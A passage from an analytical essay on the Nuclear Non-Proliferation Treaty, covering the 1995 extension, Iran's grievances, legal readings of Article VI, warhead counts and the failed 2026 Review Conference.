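| Strengthened review process | Three preparatory meetings before each Review Conference, and a mandate to recommend future steps | The meetings take place, but the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 agreed no final document |
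| Principles and Objectives | A complete test ban by 1996, and talks on ending production of bomb material | The General Assembly adopted the test ban on time, but it is not in force; there is no treaty on bomb material |
| Middle East resolution | A zone free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone, and Israel remains outside the NPT |

Arab states gave their support in return for the resolution on the Middle East. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, which called on all states in the region to join the NPT but did not name Israel. Indonesia secured a link between the first two texts, so that the new review meetings would check whether states were keeping to the Principles and Objectives.

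Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, told the delegates that they had not agreed to "the permanence of nuclear apartheid between nuclear haves and have-nots". But that September Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, asked the General Assembly what qualified some countries "to possess the means of mass destruction in perpetuity".

Critics say that the non-nuclear states gave up a deadline in exchange for promises they could not enforce. By 2000, according to Sweden's disarmament ambassador, many states felt that the five nuclear-weapon states had largely failed to honour the 1995 agreements. The non-nuclear states could not reverse the extension, and the only threat each had left was to withdraw from the treaty.

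The critics are right about the exchange but probably overrate what the non-nuclear states had to give up. The 1995 deadline had not stopped the world's nuclear stockpile from growing by more than half between 1970 and its peak in the mid-1980s, though it did add to the pressure for a test ban as it approached. Extending the treaty for successive periods might have created such pressure again around 2020 and would not have endangered the ban, so the non-aligned states' worst mistake was to give that proposal so little support.

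### The New Agenda Coalition and the ban treaty

Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden launched the New Agenda Coalition in June 1998, a few months before Brazil joined the NPT. Slovenia, which wanted to join NATO, left almost immediately under American pressure. The founders feared that the treaty's 1995 extension had made the five arsenals look permanently legitimate, and they wanted to establish that they were not. They did not dispute the treaty's classes. South Africa spoke of the states that it "recognizes as nuclear weapon states" and asked them to commit themselves to eliminating their weapons.

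This approach won the coalition direct negotiations with the five at the 2000 Review Conference, where it obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Henrik Salander, Sweden's ambassador, told Egeland that several other non-nuclear states afterwards "positively begged" to become members. The coalition, which had formed to challenge an exclusive group, admitted none of them. It is still asking the five to disarm, and after the 2026 conference it said it had expected more flexibility from them.

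Some members of the coalition and other non-nuclear states stopped waiting for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies had boycotted the negotiations.

The ban treaty's parties closed their first Review Conference in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also took nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but did not settle its long-term funding, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The NPT's members had failed to agree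 on anything of substance six months earlier, but consensus is easier for the ban treaty's parties because none of them has nuclear weapons to give up.

### Iran's complaint from inside

Unlike India and Pakistan, Iran is a party to the treaty, so it can complain of a broken bargain. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the Review Conference in April that the United States had ignored its disarmament duty for 55 years. He added that 31 years had passed without any action on the Middle East resolution, which he called essential to the treaty's 1995 extension.

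Najafi's newest complaint was about two wars in less than nine months, in which the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Bahreini (2026), Iran's envoy in Geneva, had called the two countries "two nuclear-armed aggressors". Najafi asked the conference to reaffirm an absolute prohibition on such attacks. He also wanted a plan with set dates for eliminating all nuclear weapons, pressure on Israel to disarm and join the NPT, and recognition of a right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment.

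The attacks are the clearest example of the inequality, because Iran has to accept inspection of all its nuclear material and neither attacker does. The NPT itself has no article prohibiting the bombing of a safeguarded site.

Iran's conduct weakens its case. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. The finding followed a long dispute over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, though it let them visit some undamaged ones. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions,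 to report Iran to the Security Council.

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks. This partly answers the 2026 findings, because inspectors cannot safely enter a ruined plant, but it does not answer the finding of June 2025, which came before the attacks. Najafi had also claimed in April that all of Iran's enriched uranium had always been under the IAEA's fullest supervision. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's report of 1 September 2026 that it could not verify the status of the bombed facilities or the material in them.

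Iran's breach does not excuse the bombing. Under the IAEA's rules, a case of non-compliance goes to the Board and then to the Security Council, and the rules do not authorise another state to use force. In 2006 that procedure led to binding demands and then to sanctions. It is unlikely to lead to either now, because Russia and China voted against the September referral and can veto Council action.

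Iran has gained some diplomatic cover, though complaining about the first attack did not prevent the second. The Non-Aligned Movement nominated it as a vice-president of the 2026 conference, over American objections, and Niger joined Russia and China in voting against the referral. Russia and China probably acted more from rivalry with the United States than from agreement with Iran's argument.

### Did protest steady the hierarchy?

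Egeland argues that protests of this kind have helped to preserve the order they attack, and identifies three waves, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and from about 2012 to 2017. Each wave began when the nuclear powers seemed to have given up on disarmament and other states felt they were being treated as inferiors. Non-nuclear states then pushed for new forums, members or rules. In the first two waves they won these, along with new promises from the nuclear powers, and their anger subsided even though the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Egeland writes that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations.

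The first wave fits this account well. Yugoslavia threatened to leave the NPT after the disappointing Review Conference of 1975. Yugoslavia and other non-aligned states then tried instead to reform the UN's disarmament bodies. In 1978 the General Assembly declared at a special session that all states had a right to take part "on an equal footing" in talks affecting their security.

The Geneva disarmament committee became less able to act as more states gained an equal footing in it. When it expanded in 1969, the number of non-aligned members rose from eight to twelve, and the joint memoranda setting out their common proposals became rare. By 1999 the body had well over sixty members, any of which could block a decision.

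The second wave is harder to credit to protest alone, because the end of the Cold War just before it made many agreements easier. Its results were also more than symbolic. Since the test ban of 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020.

The weakest part of the thesis is the claim that protest and promises kept the treaty together. Richard Butler, an Australian disarmament ambassador, recalled credible informal talk before the 2000 conference that a bloc of non-aligned states might leave the treaty, and he believed the conference's outcome prevented this. But diplomats can talk of leaving without intending to, and most of these states also had reason to stay because they did not want certain neighbours to acquire nuclear weapons.

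Egeland replies that states concerned only with security would have pressed hardest for better inspections or guarantees, which were achievable, and would have criticised nuclear-armed states outside the treaty at least as much as those inside. This is good evidence that status mattered to the protesters, but it is not evidence that the concessions on status kept them in the treaty. Egeland also concedes that some governments may have demanded disarmament because they were confident it would not happen.

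Events since the thesis appeared give some reason for doubt. Three Review Conferences in a row have now ended without the nuclear-weapon states joining an agreed renewal of their promises, yet members have not left en masse. Iran, the only member openly debating an exit, is reacting to being bombed. Perhaps members stayed all along because they feared their neighbours, or perhaps the ban treaty has given frustrated states another forum. Egeland hoped that the ban treaty might end the cycle because it rejects the hierarchy. So far its parties have held meetings and adopted declarations, while the nine nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons, much as they did after the earlier waves.

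## Have the nuclear-weapon states broken the Article VI pledge?

No court has ruled on whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept the Article VI pledge, and lawyers disagree about whether it obliges them to disarm or only to try. The world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as it had in 1986. But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the five have not begun talks on reducing their weapons since then, which is hard to reconcile with even an obligation only to try.

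### What the words require

The Article VI pledge opens with the words "Each of the Parties to the Treaty undertakes". Articles I to III also use "undertakes" to ban the spread and acquisition of nuclear weapons and to require states to accept inspection, so the pledge is as legally binding as those obligations.

The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith". In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that states with a duty to negotiate must aim to reach an agreement, not just attend talks. A state fails in this duty if it insists on its own position and will not consider changing it.

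Article VI calls for negotiations on "effective measures", which need not be treaties. If one government scraps a class of weapon and its rival does the same, both have taken such a measure without signing anything. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the end of the arms race, which did not come early in any ordinary sense, since the arsenals grew until 1986. The delay alone does not prove a breach, because the article required the parties to negotiate but could not ensure that they would agree.

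Article VI ends by calling for negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Nobody is negotiating one, so it matters whether nuclear disarmament has to wait for it. The article's grammar suggests that it does not, because nuclear disarmament is listed under "effective measures" and the general treaty is added as a further subject for negotiation. The preamble suggests that it does, because it refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a general treaty. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore argue that it may keep its last warheads until other states give up conventional weapons such as tanks, but it cannot reasonably argue that it may put off negotiating about nuclear weapons until then.

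### Must the talks succeed?

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The vote was 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, according to the Indian strategist Jasjit Singh in *Re-examining the 1996 ICJ Advisory Opinion*. The court answered in a 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided that using the weapons would generally be unlawful. The court did not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

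The judges then turned to disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. All fourteen of them, including one from each nuclear-weapon state, agreed that there is an obligation to pursue in good faith, and "bring to a conclusion", negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The Court described Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result". Mohammed Bedjaoui, the president, added in a separate declaration that the duty had become part of customary law, which would bind even states that have not signed the treaty, such as India.

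American officials have long preferred a narrower reading. Christopher Ford (2007) set it out in detail in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, while he was the State Department's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation. He argued that Article VI requires states only to pursue negotiations, as its text says.

Some of Ford's objections to the Court are procedural. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and he thought the Court's remarks on Article VI carried little authority and perhaps exceeded its powers because nobody had asked about that article. But the judges included the obligation in their formal answer, and the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted for it even though he considered it a side remark.

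Ford's argument from the treaty's text is better. The negotiators wrote firm duties into Articles I to III, so they could have written "pursue and conclude" in Article VI if they had meant that. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said at the time that the article did not require any disarmament agreement, because nobody could predict how the talks would turn out. Mexico's ambassador had made much the same point when he proposed the article.

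Ford also argued that the Court's reading makes no sense when applied to one state, because a government that bargained honestly would be in breach if the other side walked out and there was no agreement.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that a state breaks Article VI merely by still having nuclear weapons. It does not rule out a milder version of the Court's view, that states must negotiate to reach disarmament and not only to be seen talking. The endless Geneva talks that the Soviet delegate had in mind in 1967 would not satisfy the Court, and they probably would not count as good faith on Ford's reading either.

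Ford's test is whether a government makes a good-faith effort to negotiate. He accepted that this means judging how serious a government is, often from incomplete evidence. He also accepted that, under the treaty's wording, a state that honestly sought talks while building ever more weapons would comply, but a state that ended an arms race without seeking talks technically might not. He thought ending the arms race was plainly the better outcome. Under this test, warhead counts cannot settle the legal question, though they are evidence of whether a government means what it says.

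Ford added that because the article binds every party, if the United States is in breach, so are most other members, few of which have done anything about general disarmament. That is fair on general disarmament, but the duty on nuclear weapons falls more heavily on the states that have them, because a state such as Fiji has no warheads to bargain with. Ford replied that states without nuclear weapons can still help to prevent new arms races by enforcing the ban on new arsenals.

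### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. Six of them had not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, according to the Indian news site The Wire, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The claim against Britain rested on Article VI and customary law. India and Pakistan are not parties to the treaty, so the claims against them rested on customary law alone.

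On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases without considering whether any state had broken an obligation. They held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims. The International Court of Justice's press release on the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), explains that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other side thought it was in breach.

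The Marshall Islands made its clearest accusation at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, where its delegate said that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The majority found this too general because he named no country and described no particular conduct. The majority also noted that the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and that Britain had not attended. The lawsuit itself could not create a dispute that did not already exist.

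The votes were close:

| Respondent | That there was no dispute | Not to proceed to the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 to 8, with the president's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 | By majority |

The Indian figures come from the International Court of Justice's release on that case. The vote on Pakistan comes from *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the law firm Fietta.

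Judge Peter Tomka thought there was a dispute with India but still voted against hearing the merits of the case. He reasoned that the Court could not judge one nuclear power's conduct in negotiations while the others were absent. This is a more serious obstacle than the lack of notice, which a letter to London or New Delhi could have fixed. Ford makes a similar point, that one state cannot conclude a negotiation by itself.

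India argued that there was no dispute because it wanted disarmament too. It said it was the only nuclear-armed state that co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution following up the 1996 opinion, and that the Marshall Islands had not supported this resolution in nine of the ten years from 2003 to 2012. It also relied on exceptions attached to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, including one for self-defence. India thus endorsed the duty to conclude disarmament talks but denied that the Court could examine whether India was fulfilling that duty.

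The dismissals do not mean that Britain, India or Pakistan complied. In 2017 Britain made a second attempt harder by withdrawing its consent to cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part.

### The number of weapons

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. These figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists. The 2026 total includes 2,442 warheads that armed forces have retired but not yet dismantled. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles and available for use.

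Comparing the 9,745 with the 1986 peak would be misleading. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) explains that global totals include retired warheads, which national stockpile figures leave out.

| | Military stockpile | Retired | Trend in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | Possibly growing |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | Shrinking slowly |
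| China | 620 | 0 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 80 | Stable |
| Britain | 225 | 0 | Probably about to grow |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | 0 | Growing, except Israel's |

All of these are estimates, and the ones for Israel and North Korea are especially uncertain.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of a yearbook by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect that more warheads may soon be added each year than are dismantled, which would make the total rise too.

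Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall in warhead numbers since 1986 happened in the 1990s. Recent agreements therefore account for little of it, though governments like to credit arms control treaties. Two earlier treaties mattered more: one signed in 1987, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, and START I, signed in 1991, which cut both countries' long-range forces. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through public announcements rather than a treaty. The treaties limited missiles, bombers and the number of warheads each side could deploy on them, but none obliged either side to destroy the warheads themselves.

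The American and Russian cuts still count under Article VI, which calls for effective measures and does not require treaties. In 2007 Ford fairly described his country's progress as "enormous". Even after the recent growth, there are far fewer usable weapons than when the treaty was signed.

### Progress towards elimination

A government that meant to give up its nuclear weapons might keep them for many years while it negotiated, but it would have less reason to order replacements designed to last for decades. All five nuclear-weapon states are renewing their forces. The United States is building a new land-based missile, submarine and bomber. The missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than planned and is at least four years late, so the missiles it replaces will have to stay in service until at least 2050. Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era long-range forces, and in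 October 2025 it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260 instead, and it is now buying twelve American aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs.

China is expanding its arsenal the fastest of the five. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon has forecast that it will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Sethi and Samudra estimated that China had added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, but Kristensen and Korda put the growth in 2025 at only 20, from 600 to 620, so the build-up may have slowed. The Chinese stockpile is still about a sixth of the American one.

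No article of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from renewing their arsenals, and a state with old weapons has to keep them safe. But Kristensen and Korda note that the current programmes go well beyond maintenance.

The five have also made more specific promises than Article VI. At the 2000 Review Conference, all parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out the article, including the "unequivocal undertaking". The table compares the steps with the situation in late 2026.

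| Step agreed in 2000 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Bring the test ban treaty into force | Not in force: nine required states have yet to ratify |
| 2. No nuclear tests until then | No declared tests by the five, but Washington accuses China of a secret one in 2020 |
| 3. Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material within five years | Negotiations have not begun |
| 4. Set up a body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament | Discussions, no negotiations |
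| 5. Make cuts irreversible | The United States still stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads |
| 6. "Unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate arsenals | None of the five has set a date |
| 7. Bring the START II arms treaty into force, agree START III and keep the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never took effect, and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
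| 8. Complete a scheme for the IAEA to check surplus American and Russian bomb material | The scheme never came into operation |
| 9. More unilateral cuts, more openness, lower alert and a smaller role for nuclear weapons | Some cuts, then less openness; about 2,100 warheads are on high alert |
| 10. Put surplus bomb material under inspection | Done in part; Russia suspended a plutonium disposal agreement in 2016 |
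| 11. Reaffirm general disarmament as the final aim | Reaffirmed in words |
| 12. Report regularly on Article VI | Uneven reports, with no standard set of figures |
| 13. Develop ways to verify disarmament | Research continues, and the UN set up a new expert group in December 2025 |

The pause in testing and the research on verification have lasted best. Singh wrote that the five nuclear-weapon states made no progress on their commitments between 2000 and 2010. That judgment is a little harsh, because in 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to deploy no more than 2,200 long-range warheads each.

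The 2010 Review Conference adopted a 64-point Action Plan. The United States and Russia carried out one point the next year by bringing into force New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Another point, Action 5, committed all five nuclear-weapon states to move faster towards reducing the global stockpile of every type of nuclear weapon. The number of usable warheads continued to fall until 2017 and has risen since.

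Twelve states, eight of them American allies, called progress "inadequate", particularly on disarmament, in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). They also said the earlier commitments remained valid. This criticism is harder than Iran's to dismiss as hostility to the West, because Germany, Japan and Poland signed the document.

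Ford denied that the thirteen steps were legally binding. He pointed out that the 2000 conference called them practical steps, placed them in a report and never claimed to be interpreting the treaty. He accepted that a state could show good faith by carrying them out, but not that leaving some undone broke Article VI.

He was probably right about any single step, since a government might find a better route to disarmament than START II. But several governments have abandoned large parts of the list without offering anything comparable, and this can count as evidence against their good faith. The five are now renewing arsenals that they expect to keep for decades, rather than moving towards elimination. This goes against what they promised in 2000, even if it does not by itself breach the treaty.

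### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and both countries stopped exchanging figures that year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

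Moscow had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Washington declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports, made when the treaty expired, of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a future deal. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

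In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November President Trump was still pressing for a three-way treaty and China was still reluctant, according to Outlook India (2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*). That month Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such a statement may lead to negotiations but does not itself count as negotiating.

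### The 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to fail, and each failed for a different reason. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

In 2026 the main obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the final draft omitted an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said there were difficulties with other sections too, and never put the draft to the members for a decision.

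The document would have been weak even if they had adopted it. The United Nations account lists what disappeared from the disarmament section between the first draft and the last:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals
- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START
- a halt to producing bomb material
- stronger wording on binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons

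The final draft called for the five to hold a "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions", but not to negotiate on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed out that this was less than Article VI already requires, and accused the five of intimidating other delegations. The association campaigns for disarmament, but anyone can check its comparison of the two texts.

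The other members did succeed in keeping a passage in the draft that urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban, despite the American delegation's attempt to remove the passage. The draft would also have let members question the five in person about their national reports at the next Review Conference, in 2031. On the last day, the United States proposed saving the section on the review process by adopting it as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, so the provision for questioning the five was lost as well.

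Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force even without a final document. She said the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other states would keep to non-proliferation if they did not carry out Article VI themselves.

### Have the five negotiated in good faith?

The nuclear-weapon states reply that disarmament depends on security and that others are to blame. Ford based the first argument on the treaty's preamble, which refers to easing international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament. He concluded that all states have to help create the right conditions. He later based a diplomatic initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, on this idea. CSIS's *The Negotiator Files* covers the initiative.

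The large cuts of the 1990s support him, because they followed the end of the Cold War. But rivals have also negotiated when tension was high. Richard Nixon signed the first agreed limits on American and Soviet missiles in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Tension can explain why talks fail or move slowly, but it does not excuse a government from seeking them, especially since arms talks can themselves reduce tension.

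The United States blames China. The US delegate at the 2026 conference, Christopher Yeaw, said that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI and that Washington had therefore proposed talks among them on strategic stability and arms control. He is right that all five have these duties, but Kimball considers the offer vague and thinks that a negotiation among five states with such different arsenals could be "a formula for further inaction". Washington could also have kept the old limits with Russia while it looked for a wider agreement, without much weakening its position towards China.

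China answered that the country with the largest arsenal should go first and that it had "no interest" in the American proposal. Kristensen and colleagues count Russia's arsenal, not America's, as the largest, though both are many times the size of China's. Having a smaller arsenal is a good reason to refuse equal cuts but not to refuse talks altogether, since Article VI has no exemption for smaller arsenals and China's is growing. China could offer to stop at its present number if the two larger powers reduced theirs.

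Russia blames Washington for the end of New START. Its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, repeated the charge in July, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Russia did offer to keep the treaty's limits, which counts in its favour. But it had suspended the treaty in 2023, and in early 2024 it rejected an American proposal for arms control talks because of American support for Ukraine.

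Britain and France have much smaller arsenals and can argue that their cuts would make little difference while the larger powers are building. In *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, Ford defends Britain's record, writing that a meeting of the five states' nuclear laboratories, meant to help verify disarmament, led to little because Russian and Chinese officials were not interested in being more open. That is a reasonable defence of one British effort, but it does not explain why Britain raised its warhead ceiling. On 21 May 2026 Britain, France and the United States urged all five states to hold talks on openness and reducing risks, but did not mention reducing the number of weapons.

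Some of this blame is justified, so it is hard to show that any one state caused the failure. But Article VI puts a separate duty on each party. A state whose rival refuses to agree can still show good faith by making a definite offer and staying willing to discuss it. Kimball suggests that the five could start by freezing their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, with verification. None of them has proposed this to the others.

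Kimball concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. He is right about their conduct in 2026, even on Ford's reading. The case is strongest against China, which is adding weapons and has rejected offers of talks, and weaker against Russia, which offered to keep the old limits. It would have been much harder to make against Washington and Moscow between 1987 and 2010, when they negotiated several treaties and dismantled tens of thousands of warheads. The breach is therefore better described as a present failure to negotiate than as a promise the five never kept. They could begin to repair it by opening talks, long before any of them eliminated its nuclear weapons.

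## Has unequal treatment weakened the ban on spreading nuclear weapons?

North Korea is the only country that joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and went on to build nuclear weapons. This is a better record than one would expect of a treaty that so many members call discriminatory. Critics still warn that non-nuclear states will not keep to the ban for ever if the five nuclear-weapon states neglect Article VI. So far the inequality seems to have reduced goodwill towards the treaty and somewhat reduced cooperation on inspections, but there is little sign that it has led any member to build a bomb.

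### From resentment to the bomb

The critics' warning depends on a chain of causes, and each step needs separate evidence, because a government can resent the treaty and still comply with it.

| Step | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The unmet pledge causes resentment | Complaints grow when the five neglect disarmament and ease when they act |
| Resentment reduces cooperation | Governments refuse inspections, sanctions or export controls because of Article VI, and not for some other reason |
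| Less cooperation lets weapons spread | A country gets closer to a bomb because inspections or sanctions were weaker |

There is good evidence that the unmet pledge to disarm causes resentment. Most of that evidence comes from the waves of protest that Egeland linked to stalled disarmament. It is harder to test whether this resentment has weakened the ban on spreading nuclear weapons.

Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, examined the whole argument, which he calls the "linkage hypothesis", in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012). He weighed the reasoning on both sides but did not run a statistical test. A shorter version, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, separates the indirect link in the table from a direct one, in which a state builds nuclear weapons in response to those of the five. His example is India, whose leaders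 often cited China's bomb. The direct link depends on fear, so in India's case a fairer treaty would have broken it only by disarming China.

### Kennedy's forecast

On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four when he spoke. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel as well as India, which had exploded one device but had no arsenal. Today there are nine. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation official, points out that the number was the same thirty years before he wrote, because South Africa had since given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired some.

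The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one. Forecasts then were also based largely on which countries could build a bomb, and many that could did not want one. Philipp Bleek, who studies proliferation, counted more than thirty states that have at some time explored acquiring nuclear weapons. Most gave up the idea, some before the treaty existed.

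Predictions that the treaty would collapse have done no better. Alva Myrdal wrote after the 1975 Review Conference that a great many nations were giving up hope of stopping further proliferation. In 1982 American intelligence agencies concluded that the non-proliferation regime "clearly is in trouble". The first bomb test by a country that had joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state came 24 years later. This record is a reason to doubt those who now predict collapse because three Review Conferences have failed, though it does not prove them wrong.

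### Do members behave better than non-members?

Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The first three had not joined the treaty when they did so. This could mean that membership restrains states, but a government that wanted a bomb also had an obvious reason not to join. The treaty may therefore not have changed any government's decision about whether to build one.

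In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these two explanations. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to commit itself to treaties in general, then compared NPT members with non-members that were similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of thirteen quantitative studies, which had reached conflicting results.

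This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but the method accounts better for a general reluctance to join treaties than for a specific wish for a bomb. India, for example, has joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so its record on other treaties would not explain why it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

CSIS asks whether anyone can identify the treaty's effect at all. *Evaluating the NPT*, on former American official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, raises the same doubt. Nobody can observe what would have happened over the past fifty years without the treaty, and Ford thinks American pressure and security guarantees may have done more to keep states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

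The treaty could plausibly have an effect of its own. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that inspections reduce each government's uncertainty about what others are doing and make cheating harder. It adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal before it tested a nuclear weapon.

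### Who complained and who cheated

Mexico, Sweden, Ireland, New Zealand, Indonesia and Malaysia have criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for decades, and none has pursued a bomb as a member of the treaty. If resentment led to weapons programmes, these countries should have been among the most likely to start one, because they are among the loudest critics inside the treaty.

The members that secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon had more pressing motives. Iraq had been at war with Iran and saw Israel as an enemy, and North Korea faced South Korea and the United States. Taiwan and South Korea, which both worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, depended on American protection and worried that it would end.

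Two countries fit the argument better. Iran complains of discrimination and has broken its safeguards obligations, but it also has two nuclear-armed enemies that have bombed it. Yugoslavia revived its weapons research in 1974 and threatened to leave the treaty the next year. But its leader, Josip Broz Tito, acted after India's nuclear explosion, and he may have resented the privileges of the five recognized nuclear powers less than being overtaken by India, another leading non-aligned country.

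Many of the angriest states reacted by adopting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By joining it, they promised a second time never to have nuclear weapons, which is not what we would expect if resentment of unequal treatment weakened support for the ban.

### Why states keep a treaty they dislike

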